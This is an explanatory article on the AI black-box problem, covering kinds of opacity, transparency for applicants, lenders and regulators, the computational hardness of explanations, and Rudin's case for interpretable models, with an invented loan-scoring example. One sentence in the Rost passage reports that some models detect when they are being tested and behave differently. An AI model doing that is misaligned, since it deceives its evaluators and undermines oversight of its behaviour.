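# AI transparency and the black box: limits on knowing, disclosing and using information about how AI systems decide

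## What the black box is and what keeps it closed

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden from them or too hard for them to understand. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised the phrase for algorithms with his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*. The term now covers many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that banks use to score borrowers, courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use to read X-rays.

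A system is opaque to a person who lacks knowledge they need about how it reaches its outputs. Transparency is the availability of information about the system to some audience, through disclosure, explanation or inspection. Few people oppose transparency in the abstract. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which it was the most common principle. People disagree about what information has to be available, and to whom.

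### Written rules and fitted numbers

Programmers used to write decision software from the top down. A bank's programmer might write a rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income. Anyone who can read the code can then find the line that contains the reason a particular applicant was refused.

In machine learning, developers instead collect records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. They choose a type of model, in effect a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs a record through the formula, compares the prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across all the records, often many times. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that the problem arises here because developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and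 the data, but usually not the final parameter values, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. This is also why people want such systems, since training can find patterns that no programmer would have thought to write down.

The source code of a trained system is therefore a poor place to look for the reasons behind its decisions. It contains instructions for combining the numbers and adjusting them, and the same code trained on another bank's records would produce different decisions. Larsson and Heintz argue that programmers are very unlikely to have written harmful discrimination into the code, and that unfair outcomes tend to emerge from the interaction between the data and the learning algorithm, where a reviewer of the code will probably miss them.

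Having the parameters as well helps less than one might expect. Zednik points out that developers typically have them and are still often the first to ask for further explanation. The effect of one parameter depends on the values of many others, and a pattern that matters to the output need not correspond to any single number. Current language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). A model becomes unreadable because of its size and these interactions, not simply because it was learned from data. A short decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) can also be learned from data, and a trained person can follow its whole calculation. Specialists call such a model interpretable.

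### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a trained model to score applicants and approves anyone with 45 points or more. The lender and its numbers are invented. Two problems can appear in an applicant's record, a late payment and a short credit history, and the model's scores are these:

| Applicant's record | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 60 |
| Late payment alone | 40 |
| Short credit history alone | 50 |
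| Both | 20 |

One applicant has both problems, scores 20, and gets a refusal letter with no reasons. The applicant does not know the score or the threshold and has never seen the table.

If the applicant complains, the lender could be "transparent" in several ways. It could disclose the code, the parameters and the documents that describe the training data. It could explain this one refusal. Or it could let an outsider inspect the system by running the model on their own test cases, going through the records and questioning the staff. These methods serve different purposes. Publishing the code would not help the applicant understand the refusal. An explanation might satisfy the applicant without showing a regulator how the lender treats everyone else. An inspection under a confidentiality agreement could settle the regulator's question, but the public would have to trust the regulator's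 account.

Almada (2023) argues in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* that disclosure is a precondition for explanations, not an alternative to them. The worry is that a lender writing its own explanation could shape it to suit itself, and nobody outside could tell without information about how the system was built and used.

Joel Walmsley, a philosopher at University College Cork, separates "outward" transparency, which concerns the relations between a system, its developers and its users, from "functional" transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings. An organisation can often provide the outward kind easily. The lender can state that it uses a model, who built it and what it is for, but explaining how the model arrives at 20 may be much harder.

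### Who needs to know what

Much of this literature borrows a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when writing about computer simulations in science. A system is opaque relative to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the elements that the person could cite to explain an output. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person, and what would remove it depends on who that person is and what they are trying to do. Zednik shows this for a loan-scoring system much like the one above.

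The applicant needs to know which facts about them counted towards the refusal, at least so that they can check those facts and contest the decision if any are wrong. They don't need to know how the model represents income internally. Past borrowers, whose records were used to train the model, have a smaller claim, since they may want to know what personal data the lender has kept.

The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Some of what it needs to know is mundane. A clerk has to know the format for a date of birth, because a date typed in the wrong order can make the score meaningless. A back-office colleague has to know what the score means before acting on it. In Zednik's example, the employee must recognise that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.

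A regulator looks for patterns across many applicants, such as whether the model associates a foreign place of birth with high risk. An explanation of one refusal will rarely settle that. The developer (legally the "provider" when it puts the system on the market) needs the most detailed knowledge, namely which parameters or internal patterns turn an input into an output, because it has to change them when the regulator objects.

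The public has no role in Zednik's scheme. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on European Union technology law, fills part of that gap. EU policy documents call for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to understand in general terms how such systems work. Söderlund finds that EU law gives oversight bodies much fuller access than it gives individuals, and argues that the oversight bodies' access matters more for enforcement. If that is right, the public also needs to know whether anyone competent is using that access.

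Zednik concludes that the applicant, the back-office employee and the regulator do not need to look inside the box, because they want to know which facts about the world the score tracks, such as a late payment or a birthplace. To find that out, they have to look at the data and the environment. This is convincing for the applicant, but it is less obviously enough for a regulator, who may have to know something about the internals before trusting that behaviour on a few thousand test cases will hold for the next million applicants.

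### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* separated three causes of these people so often failing to get what they need. Earlier debate had conflated the three, and most later writing on the question starts from her article. A blog post from the same year, *What's happening inside the black box?*, explains each cause and suggests a remedy for it.

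The first is deliberate secrecy. A firm or government conceals how its system works because the method is commercially valuable or because people who understood it could game it. Google guards its search ranking for both reasons. People can end this kind of secrecy by changing the laws that protect it. Where full disclosure would ruin a system's accuracy, the post suggests having auditors examine it on the public's behalf, as happens with medicines.

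Technical illiteracy can keep the box closed even when nothing is concealed. The lender could post every line of code online, and most applicants could do nothing with it. The remedies are slow, such as teaching programming in school or training journalists to explain technical matters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects mildly to the term "technical illiteracy", since not all practical human limits come from illiteracy. Given only an afternoon, an expert could make no more sense of a billion parameters than a novice could.

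Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from the scale of machine learning and how it works. The system processes what she calls "billions or trillions of data examples" with thousands of properties, and it changes its own rules as it trains. Its procedure does not match the way people reason. Ordinary software adds to the problem, because large teams patch programs together from older code until nobody understands the whole. New laws and better schooling do not remove this kind of opacity. The remaining option is to build the system differently, which is difficult once an organisation depends on it.

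The scheme is useful because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause of opacity won't work. COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a fairly simple statistical model. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Trade-secret protection prevents that access, so a disclosure order would largely solve the problem. The same order served on the maker of a large neural network would produce a very long list of numbers that wouldn't, on their own, explain how the network decides.

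Other writers classify opacity differently. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes "accidental" opacity, which arises from secrecy, thin documentation or bad interface design, from opacity "per se", which belongs to complex models and persists even for experts with full access. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) separates opacity that comes from power from opacity that comes from the processing method, then adds a "deep" kind that concerns the information itself and how well it holds up against new methods or additional data. Rost extends the list to six types. One of his additions, which has no counterpart in Burrell, identifies a limit to what access can reveal. Some recent models detect that they are being tested and behave differently during the test, so an evaluator with all the parameters may still not know how the model will act in use. Rost offers the scheme as a hypothesis,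 and it rests on his own reading of six cases.

### Knowledge, rules and practice

Burrell sorted opacity by its cause. Someone who wants an answer from the lender may find it more useful to sort the constraints by what would have to change before they could get one. For epistemic constraints, it is the state of knowledge; for normative constraints, a rule; and for functional constraints, only the circumstances.

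An epistemic constraint is a limit on what anyone, including the developer, knows or can grasp about how a system reaches its outputs. Söderlund cites a 2018 report by John Zech and colleagues on a system trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. The system had learned to associate the disease with hospital-specific markers, such as metal tokens visible in the images. The difficulty was finding out what the system had learned, not secrecy. Söderlund adds that even careful testing can leave some questions open, such as how a model will behave on unfamiliar data and how it will affect particular groups over the years.

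Limits of this sort can move. Humphreys also described a stricter, "essential" opacity, in which a person cannot come to know the relevant elements at all, but as Zednik explains, "cannot" here depends on the person's time, money and computing power, and better tools stretch all of these. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* is less hopeful and expects that machine learning will often leave some opacity in principle as well as in practice. (Human decision-makers are partly opaque too, and courts manage without inspecting their brains.)

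A normative constraint is a legal or moral rule about who is entitled to information and what others may withhold. Some of these rules favor disclosure. European data-protection law, for example, gives people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers dispute how far that claim extends. Other rules restrict disclosure, sometimes for good reason. The lender's training records contain the finances of thousands of other borrowers, whose privacy counts against publishing the records even if researchers could learn a great deal from them.

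Functional constraints are practical features of the system, the organisation or the recipient that stop information from being obtained or used, even though somebody has it and no rule forbids sharing it. For example, the developer may never have written the documentation, or the only engineer who understood the model may have left. Rost describes this problem at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers can assess each device, but overseeing all of them strains an agency that is losing staff. Applicants face the same type of constraint. Söderlund quotes the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who describe individuals as "mostly too time-poor, resource-poor" and lacking in expertise to make much use of their rights.

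Two of Burrell's forms fit this division fairly well. Technical illiteracy is functional, because the knowledge exists but the recipient cannot use it, and the opacity of scale is largely epistemic. Deliberate secrecy is partly normative and partly functional. A trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps. Its legal protection is a normative constraint, because it affects whether a court will order the lender to reveal the model, and on what terms. Firms' everyday secrecy is functional, and consists of non-disclosure agreements, unanswered letters and sales contracts under which the buyer never sees how the product works. Söderlund observes that most AI providers keep the inner workings of their software confidential, so even a decision tree can become a black box to outsiders, including regulators.

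How secret information is in practice can differ from how far the law protects it. A firm may mark material "confidential" that no court would protect, and an applicant who cannot afford to challenge the claim does not get the material. A statute may entitle a regulator to everything, yet the regulator may still wait months for files in a usable form. New legislation or a judgment can change the legal protection, but changing the practice takes measures such as tougher purchasing contracts, enforced record-keeping duties, and inspectors with enough time to visit.

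Removing one obstacle often exposes another. Suppose a judge orders the lender to give the refused applicant everything it has on the model. The lender bought the model from an outside firm and has only a user manual and a password. A second order makes that firm hand over the parameters. The applicant cannot read them and hires an expert, who recomputes the score, gets 20, and confirms that the software worked as designed. But the expert may be unable to explain why the design yields 20 for this person in terms the applicant could recognise as a reason.

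## The view that opacity is built into the models

The expert who recomputed the refused applicant's score had everything a court could order the lender and its supplier to hand over, but still could not give a reason for the refusal. Some philosophers and computer scientists would expect the same problem with any large model, however much its owners disclosed. They think the calculation itself, or the training that produced it, makes a model hard to explain, and that secrecy and poor documentation only add to the difficulty.

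Several arguments support this view. They concern how many steps a person can follow, how little anyone understands about training, and how long a computer needs to find certain explanations. Any one of them could fail and the others could still hold.

### More steps than anyone can follow

Most of these writers start from Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to anyone who does not yet know all of its epistemically relevant elements, such as someone who has not read the manual. Humphreys (2008; in print 2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, also defines a stricter, "essential" form, in which such knowledge is "impossible, given the nature of" the person, so reading the manual would not be enough.

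Before the 1940s, scientists working out a theory's predictions could check the steps themselves or divide the checking among colleagues. The computer simulations that Humphreys studied have so many steps that no group of people could reproduce them in practice. The same is true of a large neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple units (neurons). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (the model's parameters), adds up the results and passes on an output. Someone who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to work through a billion weights for a single loan applicant.

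After the 32 years, this person would have the score and a very long list of intermediate results. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. This is a better argument than the one about the length of the calculation, because it applies even to a reader with unlimited patience.

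The strength of the claim of essential opacity depends on what "impossible" means. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif, like Zednik, takes it to mean a practical limit on a particular agent, not a logical one. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Humphreys himself wrote that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now solve by brute calculation.

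Humphreys was more pessimistic about deep neural networks, which have many layers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) reconstructs his later writing on what he called "representational opacity". In a deep network, information about any one feature of the world is implicit and spread over many numbers. A psychiatrist who designs a model by hand might choose cortical thickness as an input, and can defend that choice to colleagues. A network that builds its own measures from raw brain scans may rely on something no psychiatrist has a name for. Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the loss of control, since scientists still control other important parts of a machine-learning system. That is a fair point about science, but the lender's control over its training data and threshold does not explain to the loan applicant why they scored 20.

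### Knowing the code but not the rule

Someone can trace a whole calculation and still not know how it works. Kathleen Creel explains this in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) by distinguishing three things a person can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, with particular data on a particular machine.

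A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey had functional transparency but not structural transparency. They knew which model they wanted to compute, but when they compared the results from two standard software packages, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Scientists who fly telescopes on balloons may understand both the algorithm and the code and still get bad data, because cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics. To find that fault, they need to know what happened during that particular run.

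With neural networks, people usually lack functional transparency. Given the weights and an input, an expert can trace every neuron's response through to the output, at least in a smaller network, but still does not know what rule the network has learned or how much each neuron contributed to the result. The developer knows the training algorithm because a person wrote it, but nobody wrote the rule it produced. The lender's expert could likewise rerun the calculation for one applicant but could not state the rule.

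Creel uses the distinction to argue against Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a calculation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. Even trivial programs run too fast to watch, and programmers read the logs afterwards, so speed is not the obstacle. Checking a long program could take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not see how the steps combine. The problem also arises outside machine learning. Climate modellers join many sub-models and patch the joins with fixes that have no basis in theory, until the description of the model no longer matches what it computes.

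Creel still thinks transparency is worth seeking, and proposes working out which kind a task requires. For example, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. If a neural network did the sorting, they would want to know the rule it used, because they could not tell from a record of every weight what sort of collision they were throwing away.

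### One output and the whole of training

Someone may be able to explain why a model refused a person but not why training produced that model, or the reverse. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and "training-opaque" if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. A doctor might similarly justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

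To find the source of each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that anyone can read, such as a small decision tree, adds one suspect property, and asks whether the model has become opaque. Nonlinearity, which many writers blame, does not make a model opaque, since small decision trees are already nonlinear, as are tax systems with thresholds. Size does, because nobody can keep a million nested if-then rules in mind. Yet a huge tree need not be training-opaque, since each number in it may be a simple statistic of the data. A network with only two parameters can be easy to read even though nobody can reconstruct how training produced it, because the result depended on the order of the examples and nobody recorded that order.

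Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that missing records do not fully explain why training is opaque. Developers have full access to the training process but still do not understand much of how the weights change during it. Stein and Raidl compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study, and find that both are sensitive to initial conditions, involve feedback and depend on context.

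Sensitivity to initial conditions means that a small difference at the start can become a large one later. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula that biologists use for population growth. Under the formula, a population that starts at 0.51 of its maximum is at about 0.53 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. For neural networks, they cite earlier experiments in which researchers changed one setting of the random distribution used to generate the starting weights. In one case, the change determined whether training settled on a solution at all. Stein and Raidl concede that the example depends on what one counts as a small change.

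In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test. They copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They then blended the two sets of final weights in different proportions and measured the error of each blend. If the blends did much worse than either trained network, the two had reached different solutions. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to cause this.

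The same experiments also limit the argument. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it does in textbook chaos. Networks that had already been pre-trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. A lender that adapts an existing model would therefore usually face much less of this instability than a developer who trains one from random starting values. Kwok and colleagues also let the networks reach similar accuracy, so the copies differed mainly in how they did the task.

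Feedback arises from the way training adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate is a small fixed number. The slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases, and it can depend on the current values of all the other weights. Each adjustment therefore alters the slopes that determine the next one. If an early step makes the lender's model penalise late payments heavily, less error remains for the weights on credit history to correct. Researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of this process for networks of realistic size. They generalise from experiments instead, and Stein and Raidl note that some of the results have failed to replicate.

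A network's context is its training data. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers taught a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied ones. The network's final performance depended on when they made the switch. In another, researchers made a change too small to see to one training image, and the retrained model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Even an expert who looks at the data beforehand often cannot tell how it will affect the network.

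Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because removing these properties would change how the systems learn. They add that reducing opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless models are built to be interpretable from the outset. Their argument does not support so broad a conclusion. Unlike a meteorologist, who cannot measure the starting state of the atmosphere exactly, a developer can save every starting weight and the order of the data, and run the training again. But developers cannot anticipate the result, and they lack a theory to explain why it came out as it did.

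None of this settles what can be known about the finished model. Søgaard points out that there is a tiny chance a random draw of starting weights would produce exactly the network that another developer reached by training. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, even though only one was trained. An applicant who asks why the model refused them is asking about the finished network. Opacity about training matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether retraining will remove a fault, or whether an equally accurate model from another training run would have approved different people.

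### Explanations that take too long to compute

Perhaps nobody needs to understand the whole model, and the applicant would accept one short, true statement about the refusal. Computer scientists have precisely defined two such statements. The *smallest change* is the fewest facts about the applicant that would have to be different for the decision to change. It is a type of counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the input that would have changed the decision. The *smallest sufficient reason* is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are.

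The refused applicant scored 20 and needed 45. Removing the late payment would have raised the score to 50, while removing the short history would have raised it only to 40. The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is therefore to remove the late payment. The late payment is also the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal, because anyone who has one scores either 40 or 20. The smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason can differ. If a lender refuses anyone with even one of three problems, an applicant with all three can cite any one of them as a sufficient reason, but would have to fix all three to get the loan.

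A person can do this by hand with two facts. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. A computer could look for the smallest change by reversing the facts in each subset and rerunning the model. At a million runs a second, it would finish in 18 minutes, but with 60 facts the same search would take about 36,500 years. Finding sufficient reasons takes more checks, because for each subset a naive search must also try every combination of the remaining facts. For 30 facts, that is about 206 trillion checks.

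Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out which models allow a shortcut. The perceptron does. It adds up a fixed number of points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a late payment always takes off 20 points, a short history 10 and a recent change of address 5. To find the smallest change, the computer ranks the applicant's problems by points lost and removes them from the top until the score clears the threshold, and no other choice could do it with fewer changes. The ranking works because each fact takes off the same number of points whatever else is in the record. In the invented lender's model, a late payment takes off 20 points on its own but 30 when the credit history is short, so it has no single place in a ranking.

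Decision trees allow a different shortcut. The computer works backwards from the final outcomes and records, at each branching point, the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reach a different decision.

Barceló and colleagues proved that a fast general method for finding the smallest change to a neural network's input that alters its decision is very unlikely to exist. They took a well-known puzzle, which asks for the fewest junctions at which to post guards so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end, and showed how to turn any such puzzle into a neural network for which the smallest change gives the answer. A fast method that worked for all networks would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

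Their results for four questions are as follows:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change? | P | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

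P means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast way to find answers would give a fast way to solve every problem in the large class NP. Most researchers believe that there isn't one, though nobody has proved it. For a coNP-complete problem the quick check works only for the answer "no", where one counterexample is enough. Problems that are Σ₂ᵖ-complete are probably harder than NP-complete ones, since even checking a proposed answer may take too long. The class #P is the counterpart of NP for counting. (Strictly, the first two rows concern yes-or-no versions, such as whether changing at most three facts would be enough.)

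Some results in the table do not fit a simple ranking of models from clear to obscure. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, a standard example of a readable model. The counting question is as hard for a perceptron as for a neural network, although a computer can efficiently approximate the answer for a perceptron. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of whether people can understand a model.

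*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the results since then. Finding the smallest change is also hard for models that combine many decision trees, and for models that compare an applicant with the most similar past cases. The survey lists sufficient reasons as easy to find for decision trees, which seems to contradict Barceló and colleagues. The conflict probably comes from two meanings of "smallest". In a tree, a computer can quickly find a reason from which no fact can be dropped, by removing facts one at a time and checking whether the rest still suffice, but finding the reason with the fewest facts is hard.

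Artelt and colleagues also prove that even an approximate answer is hard to compute. They score a proposed change by adding how far the new output misses its target to how much the applicant would have to alter. For neural networks with a single hidden layer between input and output, no fast method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large multiple of the best possible one, unless P equals NP.

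These worst-case proofs show that some neural networks are hard to explain in this way. The lender's network may not be one of them, since a network built to encode a puzzle about guards may not resemble one trained on loan records. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and call for finer analysis. Most of the proofs also assume yes-or-no facts, and much less is known about quantities such as income. In practice, developers use search methods that find a reasonably small change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest, and Artelt and colleagues report that the results are often useful.

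Whether that is good enough depends on the statement. Anyone with access to the model can check a claim that a particular change would lead to approval by running the model once with the altered facts. If the model approves the applicant, the claim is true, even if a smaller change would also have worked. The applicant may then do more than necessary, such as paying off two debts when paying off one would have been enough. A claim that certain facts were sufficient for the decision is harder to trust, because no known method can quickly confirm it in every case for a neural network. A lender could tell an applicant "with your late payment, we would have refused you whatever else was in your record" and be wrong without anyone noticing.

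### Whether parameters are the right thing to know

Zednik makes the more basic objection that calling a network opaque because nobody can follow its parameters assumes that people need to know the parameters. Zednik argues that the abstract patterns a deep network learns are far more useful for explaining what it does. On this account, the lender's expert, who had a billion numbers, was looking at the wrong level. Similarly, people explain a colleague's behaviour by what the colleague believes and wants, and nobody faults the explanation for leaving out the neurons.

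This is a good answer to the argument from the number of steps, but not to Weinberg's point about the glass of water, because it works only if someone has the higher-level description. Physicists had the concept of temperature, but nobody has yet found the equivalent for many networks. Beisbart (2026) similarly concludes in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* that opacity in Humphreys's sense applies to some machine learning but is only part of the trouble, because researchers also "currently lack" informative higher-level descriptions. Researchers who study the inner workings of models are looking for such descriptions, and each one they find weakens the case for built-in opacity.

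In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limitations of whoever is trying to understand the system. The hardness results give this view some support, since they also apply to a computer with no human limits of attention or memory. But they still depend on the question, because a computer that cannot guarantee finding the smallest change may find an adequate one in seconds.

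The claim that large models can never be explained does not hold, and the more careful of these writers do not quite make it. The claim about disclosure does hold. If Zednik is right that parameters are the wrong thing to know for most purposes, a court that orders their release gives the applicant even less than it intended. Creel's distinction also holds, because an expert can reproduce a decision exactly and still not know the rule behind it.

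The hardness results still limit what anyone can promise. Nobody knows how to guarantee the smallest change, or the smallest sufficient reason, for every decision of every neural network. A regulator that required lenders to supply either would have to accept approximate answers or restrict the models they use. Artelt and colleagues suggest that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that need exact explanations. A lender under such a rule could comply by using a perceptron whose inputs are yes-or-no facts, if such a simple model predicted repayment well enough.

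## The view that models can be made understandable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks simple models usually predict well enough, and that lenders, courts and hospitals should use them instead of trying to explain ones that people cannot understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, piece by piece, how existing large networks compute their outputs. The two programmes rarely compete, because they mostly deal with different kinds of task.

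### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A firm with a complicated model often adds a second, simpler model that imitates the first and supplies the explanations. This is a common form of post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations for decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

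The imitation must differ from the black box in some cases, or the firm could simply use the imitation instead. An imitation that agrees with the original for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. Even full agreement would not show how the black box decides, because two models can reach the same outputs from different facts. Rudin gives the example of journalists at the news organisation ProPublica, who fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

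This is a strong argument against imitations of a whole model. It is weaker against a single statement, such as "without the late payment, we would have approved you", because anyone with access to the model can run it to test the statement. Rudin objects that such statements do not help a person who has to combine the model's output with facts outside the model's inputs. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. A judge who had the formula could see the omission and allow for it.

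COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding an error.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A program called CORELS found these rules in the data by making the following total as small as possible:

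share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each added rule. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can take impractically long in the worst case, but this one took under a minute.

COMPAS is not very hard to match, though. Experts designed it by hand, and it is a black box because it is secret, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. A 2018 contest run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company, is more relevant to the lender. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that added up separate contributions from each fact, and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the readable models and the black boxes.

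Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require firms to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Firms would then at least have to try those methods, which many have no commercial reason to do, because it is hard to charge for each use of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

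### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, for most tables of data about people, a more complicated model will not be more accurate, though many data scientists assume it will. The argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect.

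The effect comes from noise, meaning here that people with identical records turn out differently. Two borrowers may have the same income, debts and history, but one loses a job and defaults. No model that uses only those records can predict both outcomes correctly. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of predicting whether someone released from prison will commit a crime within two years. The outcome may depend on whether they find work.

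Noise in the data makes simple models competitive. A very flexible model picks up chance patterns in the training records along with the real ones, so it does worse on new applicants. A developer who tests it on new applicants will notice this and switch to a less flexible type of model. Within that type, a larger share of the possible models perform nearly as well as the best one, and a large group of near-equals probably includes some that are simpler still. This is because any good complicated formula is close to others that give almost the same outputs, some of them smoother, and a wide enough range of these will include a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that such models exist under certain assumptions, and Rudin adds the condition that simple formulas must be able to approximate the complicated ones well.

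This makes a good simple model likely, but someone still has to find it. Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same applicant. Rudin sees this variety as useful because experts can choose a model that makes sense to them. But an applicant has some reason to complain if the chosen model refuses them and an equally accurate one would have approved them.

The argument is weaker when there is little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks. For images, Rudin's colleagues built a partial substitute, using networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head, with typical parts from training photographs. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

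Open-ended language tasks have no such substitute. A credit record has a few columns, each with a meaning, and the output is one number. A language model's input and output can be any text, so there is no fixed set of factors to list in a points table. Nobody has built a model that can draft a contract or answer arbitrary questions and whose reasoning a person could follow from start to finish.

### What simplicity costs

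Recent comparisons on tabular data (data arranged like a spreadsheet) support a weaker claim than Rudin's. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900. In lending, for example, AUC is the chance that a model rates an applicant who will default as riskier than one who will repay. The black box would rank about 917 of 1,000 such pairs correctly and the additive model about 900, a difference that would matter to a large lender.

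The gap varies widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven of them using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Two of the models are simple: a single decision tree and logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts. XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, beat the better of these two by 0.015 on two datasets, but by 0.19 on another. The paper's own model, a neural network whose internal features people can read, came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, so some of the gap comes from choosing too simple a type of model. Rudin makes the same point against Breiman, who in Rudin's view considered only linear formulas and the crude decision trees of the 1980s.

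*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine was one of the two best at predicting quantities. This additive model learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of facts. Methods that force a model to be very small took significantly longer to train. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

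A model can belong to an interpretable type and still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms learned by explainable boosting machines and similar methods are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against what is known about the subject. Koike forces each pairwise term into a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as an additive model without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted ones.

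Readers can also misjudge a very small model. Someone who read only the first three rows of the invented lender's table would expect an applicant with both problems to score 30, when the actual score is 20.

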